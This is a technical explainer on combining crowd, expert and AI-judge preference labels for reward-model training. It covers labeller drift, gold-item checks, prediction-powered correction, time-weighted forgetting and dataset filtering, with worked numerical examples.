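Comparisons between equally good answers can supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues had AI judges compare a short and an elaborated version of the same content, and required both versions to have the same quality score, so the judges' preference measured the bias directly. With 40 pieces of content, moving the coefficient over the same range changed the log-likelihood by 172.7. This works only if the two versions are equally good. The clauses added in this study were empty by design, but an added explanation can help a beginner, and whether it improves the answer depends on the target preference.

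### Dependence models and gold items

Models of dependence are meant to identify labellers who repeat one another's errors. Without known answers, the labels look the same whether labellers agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Dawid–Skene does not address this problem because it assumes independent errors. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the correct answers were available for setting the weights.

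Known answers are more useful for deciding whom to ask. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled set to test whether another AI judge improves predictions based on the existing judges' verdicts. If it doesn't, the method drops that judge as redundant. On LLMBar, this method used an average of 3.5 judges per item and was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for all seven. But if the people who labelled the set share the judges' bias, a biased judge will look like a good one.

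Gold items avoid this when their answers don't depend on human preference. A developer could use code that passes or fails a test, a calculation that a program can check, or a summary with a false statement inserted. Suppose the developer writes 100 pairs of answers that are equally good by construction and differ only in how confident they sound. If experts choose the confident answer in 70 of them, the developer can estimate their bias, g, at 20 points, give or take 9, which no comparison between experts and crowd could reveal.

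Trusted comparisons can also show whether a correction is worth making. Xu and colleagues apply a length correction only if the corrected model agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected model. When length was a legitimate sign of quality, the rule never applied the correction in 6,000 trials per setting with 10 or more trusted comparisons. When length was misleading, it applied the correction in only 59% of trials with 40 comparisons. The trusted comparisons can come from people or a stronger AI judge, but the rule can't detect a bias that those comparisons also contain.

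Outside answers that could reveal a shared bias exist mostly for factual questions. Experts who overrate confidence by 20 points when judging arithmetic may overrate it by more, or not at all, when judging advice about a divorce, which can't be checked against a known answer.

Gold items also test only the biases that someone thought to build into them. If every source favours some quality that nobody has recorded, comparing sources can't reveal this shared bias because it cancels out. Randomising the order of responses can't remove it because the quality belongs to the response, and a bias term can't model it without a recorded feature. Every label would have the same probability if the attraction were part of the target preference instead of the labellers' bias.

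A developer can still allow for shared bias when reporting uncertainty. In the example with a target of 50%, suppose the developer thinks shared biases typically reach about 10 percentage points in either direction. Including this widens the interval from 0.64–0.72 to about 0.48–0.88, which contains the true value. More labels from the same sources would barely narrow it. The developer has to base the 10-point figure on experience with gold items or on their own judgement, because they can't estimate it from the preference labels.

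## What happens when a labeller pool's reliability changes over time?

Developers often collect preference labels over months or years, so a source weight that suits a crowd in January may be wrong by June. The target preference can move, for example when new medical guidance makes last year's correct answer wrong. The same workers can get better with practice or worse with fatigue, and the pool's membership can change as people leave and others join. These three changes can shift the votes in the same way, but they call for different weights.

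### Do people's preferences move?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

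It is hard to say how much of this was a real change of mind. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers are better if they had tired and started taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is not possible to tell these explanations apart from people's choices without some record of their reasons.

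A preference can also change once someone has acted on an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that labellers usually judge a response immediately, before its consequences are known. A labeller might prefer a confident business plan at first but choose the other response six months later, after seeing the plan's results.

### Do the same workers get worse?

Sharp declines within a single session seem to be rare, at least on easy tasks. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reanalysed the work of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Average accuracy was about 95%. Only 18 workers (0.7%) were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images were not the cause. One of the 18 was nearly perfect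 for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

Comparing two long answers takes more concentration than recognising an animal, and labelling projects last longer than one session. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators labelling the sentiment of texts gave the same label in increasingly long runs, from an average of about 1.4 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common, which suggests that people were labelling without paying much attention.

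Standards can also shift from one day to another. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether figures of speech in research papers were annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the 2026 examples as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The examples were in random order, so the shift affected every type of example about equally. But if a developer collects all the medical comparisons in July and all the legal ones in November, a change in the workers would look like a difference between subjects.

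*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference labels for changes in labeller reliability over time. If workers start using AI tools partway through a project, a check of accuracy alone may show an improvement even as their errors become more alike.

### When the pool itself changes

The best-documented decline in reliability is on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites evidence that incoherent, inconsistent and inattentive survey answers had become more common there since 2015. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes a "bot crisis" in 2018, when many respondents failed to notice reverse-worded questions.

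Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested more than 1,300 workers in 2024. Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers passed all five attention checks, one of which asked whether someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Shimoni and Axelrod also asked each question twice in different words. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.11 among workers recruited without restrictions and about 0.7 among "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for past performance. Requiring a 95% approval rating made almost no difference. A 2019 study, however, had found good data from workers both with and without that rating.

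These studies recruited different people each time, so they can't show whether careless newcomers joined or established workers stopped trying. Survey answers are also only a rough guide to preference labels. But the gap between master and ordinary workers shows that a change in who takes part could greatly alter a platform's reliability, even if each worker's own reliability stayed the same.

Sometimes a whole pool disappears. News broke in August 2026 that Mechanical Turk, which once had more than 500,000 registered workers, would close on 30 September (Kauffman, 2026, *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*). TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reported that some insurance and travel companies were hurrying to find a replacement. A developer who has to switch platforms should treat the new one as a new source with its own weight, even if the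 instructions stay the same.

### Weighting labels by age

A power prior can handle change by treating each month of labels as a separate source. If k is a month's age and g is a number between 0 and 1, the developer gives that month a weight of g^k:

posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | experts) × L(θ | month 0) × L(θ | month 1)^g × L(θ | month 2)^(g²) × … × π₀(θ)

Weighting crowd labels by age uses the formula for several crowd pools, with one number, g, setting all the weights. To discount labels for coming from the crowd as well as for their age, the developer can use a × g^k, where a is the crowd discount and k is the labels' age.

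If the number of labels is the same each month, the monthly weights add up to 1 + g + g² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − g). At g = 0.8 the total is 5, so the crowd never counts as more than five months of full-weight labels, however long the project runs. Labels at least n months old carry a share g^n of the total weight. Labels from before a change in reliability therefore still carry 51% of the weight three months after the change, 26% after six months and 11% after ten.

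Suppose the crowd's preference for the shorter of two answers drops suddenly from 70% to 40%. With g = 0.8, the weighted average is still 55% three months later and takes five months to fall below half. With a lower g, the average would react faster but would effectively use fewer labels. When the crowd's preference doesn't change, discounting older labels only reduces precision. Even after years of collection, the average at g = 0.8 is only as precise as one from nine months of equally weighted labels.

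The best g depends on how fast the preference moves. If it takes an independent random step each month, with standard deviation q, a standard result for exponential smoothing gives

(1 − g)² / g = q² / v

where v is the variance of one month's average. With 400 labels a month and opinion evenly split, the monthly average has a standard error of 2.5 points. A g of 0.8 is then best if the preference typically moves by about 0.6 points a month. If it moves by 2 points, the best g is 0.46, which gives a memory of less than two months. Collecting more labels each month also favours a shorter memory, because recent labels alone are then precise enough.

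### Non-stationary preference optimisation

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied the same weights to language models. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), multiplies each label's loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the current time and t is when the labeller made the choice. The newest labels get full weight, and γ corresponds to g. NS-DPO trains the language model directly, but Son and colleagues derive it from a weighted Bradley–Terry loss that would work equally well for a reward model.

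They tested it on Llama 2, an older language model with 7 billion parameters, using three datasets spread over 100 time steps:

- In a set of opinion questions, the labels drifted gradually from American answers towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- In a set of general prompts, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and a different one supplied them afterwards.
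- In a set of prompts about harmful requests, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. When the switch was gradual, NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate.

With sudden changes, NS-DPO's advantage was as large as 20 points when the change came late and most labels reversed. When nothing drifted, NS-DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO. Giving the model the date of each label without changing the weights hardly helped.

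NS-DPO's largest gains over ordinary DPO are unsurprising. When every preference reversed at step 81, four-fifths of the training labels contradicted the test labels. Ordinary DPO weighted all training labels equally, while NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 gave the outdated ones about 35% of the total weight. In the experiments on harmful requests, Son and colleagues also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know.

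These tests used only simulated drift and always treated the newest preferences as correct. They therefore show that forgetting works when newer labels are better, but not what happens when newer labels are worse. Keswani and colleagues, whose later study followed real people, argue that the remedy depends on why preferences change. They suggest reweighting when people have legitimately changed their minds, and noise-tolerant training methods when the changes are random.

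### When newer labels are worse

Suppose a developer has two years of crowd labels on one type of comparison. For 21 months, 80% of the labels favoured response A. For the last three months, only 65% have. The target preference may have fallen to 65%. Or it may still be 80%, and half the workers may have started clicking at random, which would also produce a 65% vote. The table shows how far each estimate would be from the truth in the two cases, leaving out sampling error:

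| Weighting | Estimated preference for A | Error if the target moved to 65% | Error if the target stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 months equally | 78% | 13 points | 2 points |
| g = 0.8 | 73% | 8 points | 7 points |
| Last three months only | 65% | 0 points | 15 points |

Forgetting older labels helps when the preferences being estimated change, but it hurts when the labeller pool becomes less reliable. In that case, a lower g shifts weight faster from good older labels to worse new ones. Forgetting can also help when preferences are stable but the pool improves, for instance after better screening.

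Both explanations predict the same crowd votes, but new expert labels can show which is right, provided that the experts haven't drifted too. Forty expert labels would give a standard error of about 7 points here, so 65% and 80% would be about two standard errors apart. If the experts still favour A 80% of the time, the developer should keep the crowd's labels from the old months at their previous weight and discount its new ones. By the earlier formula, crowd labels with a 15-point bias are worth only about ten expert labels, however many arrive.

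Weighting each month by its measured reliability instead of its age handles both cases, because months that disagree with current experts lose weight. These are the old months when the target has moved and the new months when the pool has deteriorated. Ye and colleagues allow a separate learned weight for every dataset, but estimating 24 weights takes far more expert labels than estimating a single g.

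### Tracking each labeller's accuracy

The error models described earlier give each labeller a fixed reliability. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) allows reliability to change over time. It uses a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about a labeller's current accuracy and reweights them as answers come in.

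For example, the filter might start with just three equally likely guesses of the labeller's accuracy, 90%, 70% and 50%, which average 70%. If the labeller then gives an answer that is almost certainly wrong, the probabilities of the guesses become 11%, 33% and 56%, because a less accurate labeller is more likely to make that mistake. The average falls to 61%. Before the next answer, the filter moves each guess slightly at random, in case the labeller's accuracy has changed.

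The estimates then determine which labellers to ask next. In tests by Donmez and colleagues, this produced better labels than taking a majority vote of all labellers, and it tracked labellers' true accuracy well without gold items. In *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) also estimate how many tasks to give each worker, based on how the worker's attention changes.

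Tracking avoids the main weakness of forgetting because a label from March can still be assigned the accuracy its labeller had in March. But without gold items, tracking relies on comparing labellers with each other. If the whole pool gradually comes to favour long answers more, the consensus shifts too, and the comparison doesn't reveal the change.

Tracking reliability is also only useful if the changes are large enough to affect a decision. Mou and colleagues trained a neural network to use an expert's recent record when choosing between the expert's answer and a model's. On three tasks with simulated experts, it beat a version that ignored changes over time. For chest X-rays, they based the simulation on how radiologists' reports varied over a working week, but had to exaggerate the variation because realistic variation was too small to change which answer to use.

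### Checking with gold items

Gold items can reveal a decline that the whole pool shares. Suppose a worker normally gets 85% of them right. On 50 items, that score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 5 percentage points, so a fall to 65% is about four standard errors. If the 85% comes from only 50 earlier items, both scores are uncertain, and the fall is about 2.4 standard errors of the difference between them.

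One rule would be to investigate anyone who gets 36 or fewer of the 50 right. It would catch a worker who had fallen to 65% about 88% of the time, and would wrongly flag a worker still at 85% about 1.3% of the time, which means six or seven false alarms per round with 500 workers. It would catch a fall to 80% only 11% of the time. For a decline that small to reach two standard errors, each worker would need to label about 200 items, although the developer could pool the scores to check the crowd as a whole.

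These calculations require items with clear answers, and many preference comparisons don't have them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many labels an expert would need to inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test given the true preference rates would need roughly 100 to 500 labels. Most comparisons in those datasets were close, and on close comparisons a careful annotator and a careless one often give the same answer. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer labels.

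### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether they give the same answer. If η is the share of comparisons that an annotator judges carefully, the two methods produce these rates of agreement:

- with an expert: (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly the annotator and the expert lean the same way
- with the annotator's own earlier answer: (1 + η(1 − δ))/2, where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds.

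Suppose the annotator and the expert each independently have a 75% chance of choosing response A over response B, so c = 0.25. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 60% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 1,500 comparisons. With δ = 0.1, the attentive annotator agrees with their own earlier answers 95% of the time and the one who guesses does so 86% of the time, so about 60 repeats are enough for the same separation.

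Repeated items won't reveal a consistent mistake, though, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues. They can also fail to show a gradual change in standards. The annotator whose rate of "annoying" labels nearly doubled gave the same label on 67 of 80 hidden repeats. Of the 13 labels that changed, only two went from not annoying to annoying, too few to reveal the trend.

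A company can also use monitoring results to set annotators' pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two contracts in a mathematical model of a self-interested annotator. One pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to the score. They measure how far each contract falls short of an ideal in which the company could observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of monitored items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with the fixed bonus. Both contracts reward whatever the check measures, so paying for consistency alone would encourage annotators to adopt a quick, repeatable rule such as choosing the longer answer.

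### When workers recognise the gold items

Workers who can spot gold items can answer those carefully and rush through the rest. Suppose a worker's accuracy has fallen to 65% on ordinary comparisons, but they recognise half of the gold items and still get 85% of those right. Their gold score will be about 75%, and the rule of 36 out of 50 will catch them only 36% of the time instead of 88%. If they recognise every gold item, their score won't fall at all, and a developer who bases weights on gold scores will keep giving full weight to their careless labels.

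The experiment by Shimoni and Axelrod shows that an obvious check can reveal little about workers' reliability. Nearly all the workers passed two arithmetic questions, which looked different from the rest of the survey, but those who passed were no more reliable than the group as a whole. The experiment did not test whether workers learn to spot checks over time.

Gold items should look like ordinary comparisons and be equally difficult, and developers should replace them before workers can memorise them or share the answers. A sudden gap between a worker's scores on old and new gold items is a sign that the old ones have leaked. Developers can also have experts check a random sample of finished labels. Workers can't recognise these items while labelling because nobody has chosen them yet, but close calls are expensive to check.

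## When is it better to correct, filter or replace crowd labels?

Discounting crowd labels doesn't change their average, and an error model changes it only according to the model's assumptions. If experts and crowd workers have judged some of the same comparisons, a developer can measure the difference between their labels and correct for it. A developer can also discard labels that look wrong or replace the crowd with an AI judge.

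### Adding the measured gap

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small sample of trusted labels to correct a large set of cheap ones. Survey statisticians have used the same idea since the 1970s.

Suppose the 40 comparisons that the experts judged are a random sample of the 2,000 that the crowd judged. The crowd favoured the shorter answer in 45% of the 2,000 and in 18 (45%) of the 40. The experts favoured it in 28 (70%) of the 40. Adding the 25-point gap on the shared comparisons to the crowd's 45% on all 2,000 gives a corrected estimate of 70%. A power prior would give 57% at a source weight of 0.02, and a higher weight would move the estimate closer to 45%.

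The corrected estimate here is the same as the experts' own figure. The crowd's labels change the estimate only when the crowd favours the shorter answer at a different rate in the shared comparisons than in the full set. If the crowd had favoured it in 50% of all 2,000 comparisons but still in 45% of the 40 shared ones, the shared sample would probably contain too few comparisons in which the shorter answer does well. Adding the 25-point gap between experts and crowd to the 50% would then give 75%.

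Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a tuning weight λ:

estimate = expert share + λ × (crowd share of all items − crowd share of shared items)

The estimate uses the full correction at λ = 1 and ignores the crowd at λ = 0. Choosing λ is called "power tuning", after statistical power, and is unrelated to power priors. Unlike a source weight, λ doesn't bias the estimate toward the crowd, because the crowd's bias affects both crowd shares equally and cancels on average.

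### How much do the crowd's labels add?

Let m be the number of comparisons that the crowd labelled and n the number that the experts labelled too. Individual labels have standard deviation s_E for experts and s_C for the crowd, and the two groups' labels on the same comparison have correlation ρ. The variance of the estimate is

s_E²/n + (λ² s_C² − 2λρ s_E s_C) × (1/n − 1/m)

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = ρ s_E/s_C, and the variance becomes

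(s_E²/n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/m)]

With 40 shared comparisons out of 2,000 and a correlation of 0.6, the term in square brackets is 0.647. The estimate is then as precise as one based on 40/0.647, or about 62, expert labels alone. More crowd labels would barely help, since even an unlimited number would only lower the term to 1 − ρ² = 0.64 and raise the equivalent number of expert labels to 62.5. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive the same limit of 1 − ρ² in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* and show that no other estimate of an average can beat it while remaining unbiased in large samples.

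The correlation in the example must be below 0.6. Even if the experts had agreed every time the crowd favoured the shorter answer, it would be only 0.59. The 40 comparisons might plausibly look like this:

| | Experts favour shorter | Experts favour longer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd favours shorter | 16 | 2 |
| Crowd favours longer | 12 | 10 |

The correlation is then 0.37 and the best λ is 0.34. With that λ, the 40 expert labels are as informative as 46 would be without the crowd labels. At λ = 1 they would be only as informative as 29, so the full correction would be worse than ignoring the crowd.

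Tuning is supposed to prevent this, but *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) guarantees only in the large-sample limit that the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from expert labels alone. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is exactly unbiased only if λ is chosen independently of the expert labels. With 40 shared comparisons, a developer can't count on a gain as small as six labels.

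Discounting can do better than correction if the crowd's bias is small, because it accepts some bias in return for lower variance. At the best source weight, a very large crowd is worth up to 0.25/b² expert labels, where b is its bias. Comparing this with the gain from correction at a correlation of 0.6 gives the bias at which the two methods are equally good:

| Expert labels | Extra labels' worth from correction | Correction is better if the crowd's bias exceeds |
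|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.5 | 11 points |
| 400 | 225 | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 1,125 | 1.5 points |

Correction becomes more useful relative to discounting as expert labels accumulate, because its benefit is proportional to their number, while the crowd's bias limits how much discounted crowd labels can add. This comparison gives discounting an advantage by assuming that the developer knows the bias well enough to choose the best weight.

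### What correction requires

The comparisons that both experts and crowd label must be a random sample, or the gap measured on them may not apply to the rest. Suppose the two groups differ by 40 points on close calls and 10 points elsewhere, and half of all comparisons are close calls, so the average gap is 25 points. A developer who sent the experts only close calls would add 40 points to the crowd's 45% and estimate 85% instead of 70%.

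Developers can send more close calls to experts if they know each comparison's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly. For example, if close calls are four times as likely to reach an expert, each should count a quarter as much. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to projects in which earlier answers determine what people compare next.

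Correction also requires the experts to report the target preference. If they share a bias with the crowd, correction reproduces it in full. In the earlier example, the target was 50%, but 70% of experts and 68% of the crowd made the same mistake, so the corrected estimate would be about 70%.

Having the crowd judge the same 2,000 comparisons as the experts costs only $2,000 at $1 a label, on top of an expert bill of about $133,000. Saving on the trusted labels is harder. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to split a budget between true labels and cheaper human judgements of AI guesses. They find that if the share of true labels is negligible, the estimate doesn't converge on the right answer, however much other data the developer buys.

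### Correcting the loss

A reward model needs more than one corrected average, because the gap between experts and crowd may be large for tax questions and absent for tone. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also works on a loss:

loss = average expert loss on shared items + λ × (average crowd loss on all items − average crowd loss on shared items)

On average, this equals the loss computed with expert labels on every item. A power prior lacks the last term, which subtracts the crowd's loss on items where experts have supplied a better label.

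That subtraction can cause problems in a large network. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that at λ = 1 the corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels on the shared items. Suppose a label of 1 means the shorter answer is preferred and 0 means the longer one is. If 40 of 2,000 items are shared, the multiplier is 2,000/40 = 50, and an item that the crowd marked 0 and an expert marked 1 gets a label of 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 50. With a label above 1, the log-loss has no minimum, so a network that can memorise the item can lower its loss indefinitely by raising the shorter answer's score. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, a quarter of the pairs had human labels, which would make the multiplier 4. They lowered it to 2 by filling half of each batch with human-labelled pairs. A smaller λ and early stopping should also help.

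They tested the method on image generators, using 1,250 pairs with human labels and 3,750 with labels from an AI model. On one dataset, where the AI agreed with people 83% of the time, an older generator received these scores from an automatic measure of human preference:

| Training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 |
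| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

Human raters who didn't know which model had made each image also preferred the corrected model's images to the pooled model's, by 54% to 46% excluding ties. On a second dataset, where the AI agreed with people 93% of the time, correction helped less because there was less bias to remove.

Correction made the model worse when the extra labels carried no information. After those labels were flipped at random until only half were right, the corrected model scored 21.65, below the 21.76 from human labels alone. The method has no tuning weight, so it applies the full correction even to useless labels.

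Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied a similar correction to language models. They gave AI judges a deliberate bias towards the first answer, longer answers or the judge's own style. The judges then agreed with the trusted labels 63% to 67% of the time, much as Anthropic's crowd had agreed with its researchers. On a summarisation task, the trained models' summaries beat reference summaries at these rates:

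| Share of trusted labels | Pooled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Training only on trusted labels gave 81.6%. Across the three tasks, with a fifth of the labels trusted, correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between pooling and using only trusted labels. But all the trusted labels came from other AI models, and each result is from a single trained model.

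These experiments are good evidence that correction beats full pooling when the cheap labels are biased. The main comparisons in both studies leave out a tuned source weight, so they don't show that correction would beat a power prior.

### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

Filtering removes doubtful labels instead of adjusting for them. Liu and colleagues used it to build Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million.

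The first stage produced about 1 million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines for facts and running code to see whether it worked. These became the "gold" labels.
2. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
3. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs, taking eight when the reward model was wrong and fewer as its confidence in the right answer grew.
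4. Several AI models labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included similar gold pairs as examples, and the team combined their answers by voting.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. Pairs needed no relabelling if their existing labels matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage. AI judges decided the rest. The team also trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone as a further check.

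More data improved the reward model only after filtering. Uncurated pairs had not improved an early version, but adding curated pairs kept improving the model, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most data.

Flipping some of the 14 million rejected labels and adding them back raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain suggests that the filter had found labels that were wrong more often than right, since flipping random labels would have produced more random labels.

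The filter depended on human checking. In tests on the first round, filtering by AI alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. AI filtering gained another 0.9 points when the judges were given similar gold examples. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current models might do better unaided.

How people checked the labels also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full protocol, with search and other tools, improved it by 3.2. The two groups checked different pairs, which could account for up to 0.6 points of the difference. A developer might therefore gain more by giving crowd workers better tools than by finding the ideal discount for their unaided judgements.

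### What a filter throws away

Filtering is riskier when labels are a matter of taste. If 70 of 100 people prefer response A and a filter deletes the 30 labels that disagree with the majority, the fitted preference rises from 70% to nearly 100%. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but it overstates the share of people who prefer A.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated error rates in public datasets using software that flags suspicious labels. The software flagged 4% of HelpSteer, 39% of Anthropic's data and 48% of SHP, a set of Reddit preferences. The SHP figure probably overstates the error rate, since a model that predicts preferences poorly will flag many honest labels on close calls.

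SelectiveRM filters labels during training. It matches labels to the model's predictions for similar text and leaves a chosen share unmatched, so the labels that conflict most with labels on similar text have no effect. It needs no expert labels, but because it relies on consensus, it could discard correct expert labels that contradict the crowd.

### Should an AI judge replace the crowd?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which used texts from 14 political science papers, gives some support for replacing crowds. Its AI models agreed with the human coders substantially more than its crowd workers did. However, the coders were the study's three authors, all PhD students, rather than the people who labelled the texts for the original papers. The crowd labelled 20 texts per paper, the ten on which 13 AI models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, rather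 than a random sample.

On larger samples of 100 texts, the AI models did about as well as another student would have. In the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. Labellers in these tasks judged whether a text met a written definition, which is different from judging which of two answers people would prefer. Clearer instructions could matter more than the choice of labeller. On one task, a better codebook raised the students' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64.

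AI judges also suit PPI well. They can label every comparison in the pool, including those experts have already judged, so the overlap with expert labels costs almost nothing. But AI judges make many of the same errors, so a panel of them can't replace a small set of expert labels.

Whether to keep the crowd labels as well depends on what they add to the AI judge's. Suppose expert labels correlate at 0.6 with the AI's labels and 0.4 with the crowd's. If the AI's and crowd's labels correlate at 0.3, using both makes 40 expert labels as informative as 67, compared with 62 using the AI's alone. If they correlate at 0.67, perhaps because workers consult similar chatbots, the crowd labels add nothing.

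For factual comparisons, it makes sense to add the AI judge as a third source with its own weight, and to stop paying for crowd labels if dropping them doesn't worsen predictions of held-out expert labels. That test is wrong for questions the public ought to decide, because there the target is the preference of a representative crowd, and the AI judge needs correcting.

### Choosing among the four approaches

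| Approach | What it needs | Error it removes or reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Held-out expert labels, or a good idea of the typical expert–crowd gap | Overconfidence from a large, doubtful source | The crowd's bias, at reduced strength |
| Error modelling | Enough labels per worker, the right form of error, and some expert labels to fix the scale | Random clicks and habits that the model describes | Habits that the model omits |
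| Correction | A random sample of comparisons that both groups have labelled | The average gap between crowd and experts, whatever its cause | Chance error from a small shared sample |
| Filtering | Trusted labels to guide the filter, and a pool large enough to shrink | Labels that are clearly wrong | Mistakes that the filter also makes |

Discounting the crowd labels is the safest choice when there are a few dozen expert labels and the crowd seems nearly right. Correction becomes more attractive when experts and the crowd have both labeled hundreds of the same comparisons, or when the crowd's bias is plainly large. Error models suit projects where a few prolific workers differ greatly in how careful they are, and filtering suits huge datasets of unknown origin. None of these four methods removes a bias that the experts share.

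A developer can combine filtering with correction by replacing suspicious labels and then correcting the cleaned labels against expert labels for a random sample of the whole pool. If hard comparisons were deleted instead, the correction would apply only to the easy ones. The correction must use different expert labels from those that trained the filter. Pham and colleagues warn that a labeller fitted to the same expert labels will match them too closely, making the measured gap between the two too small.
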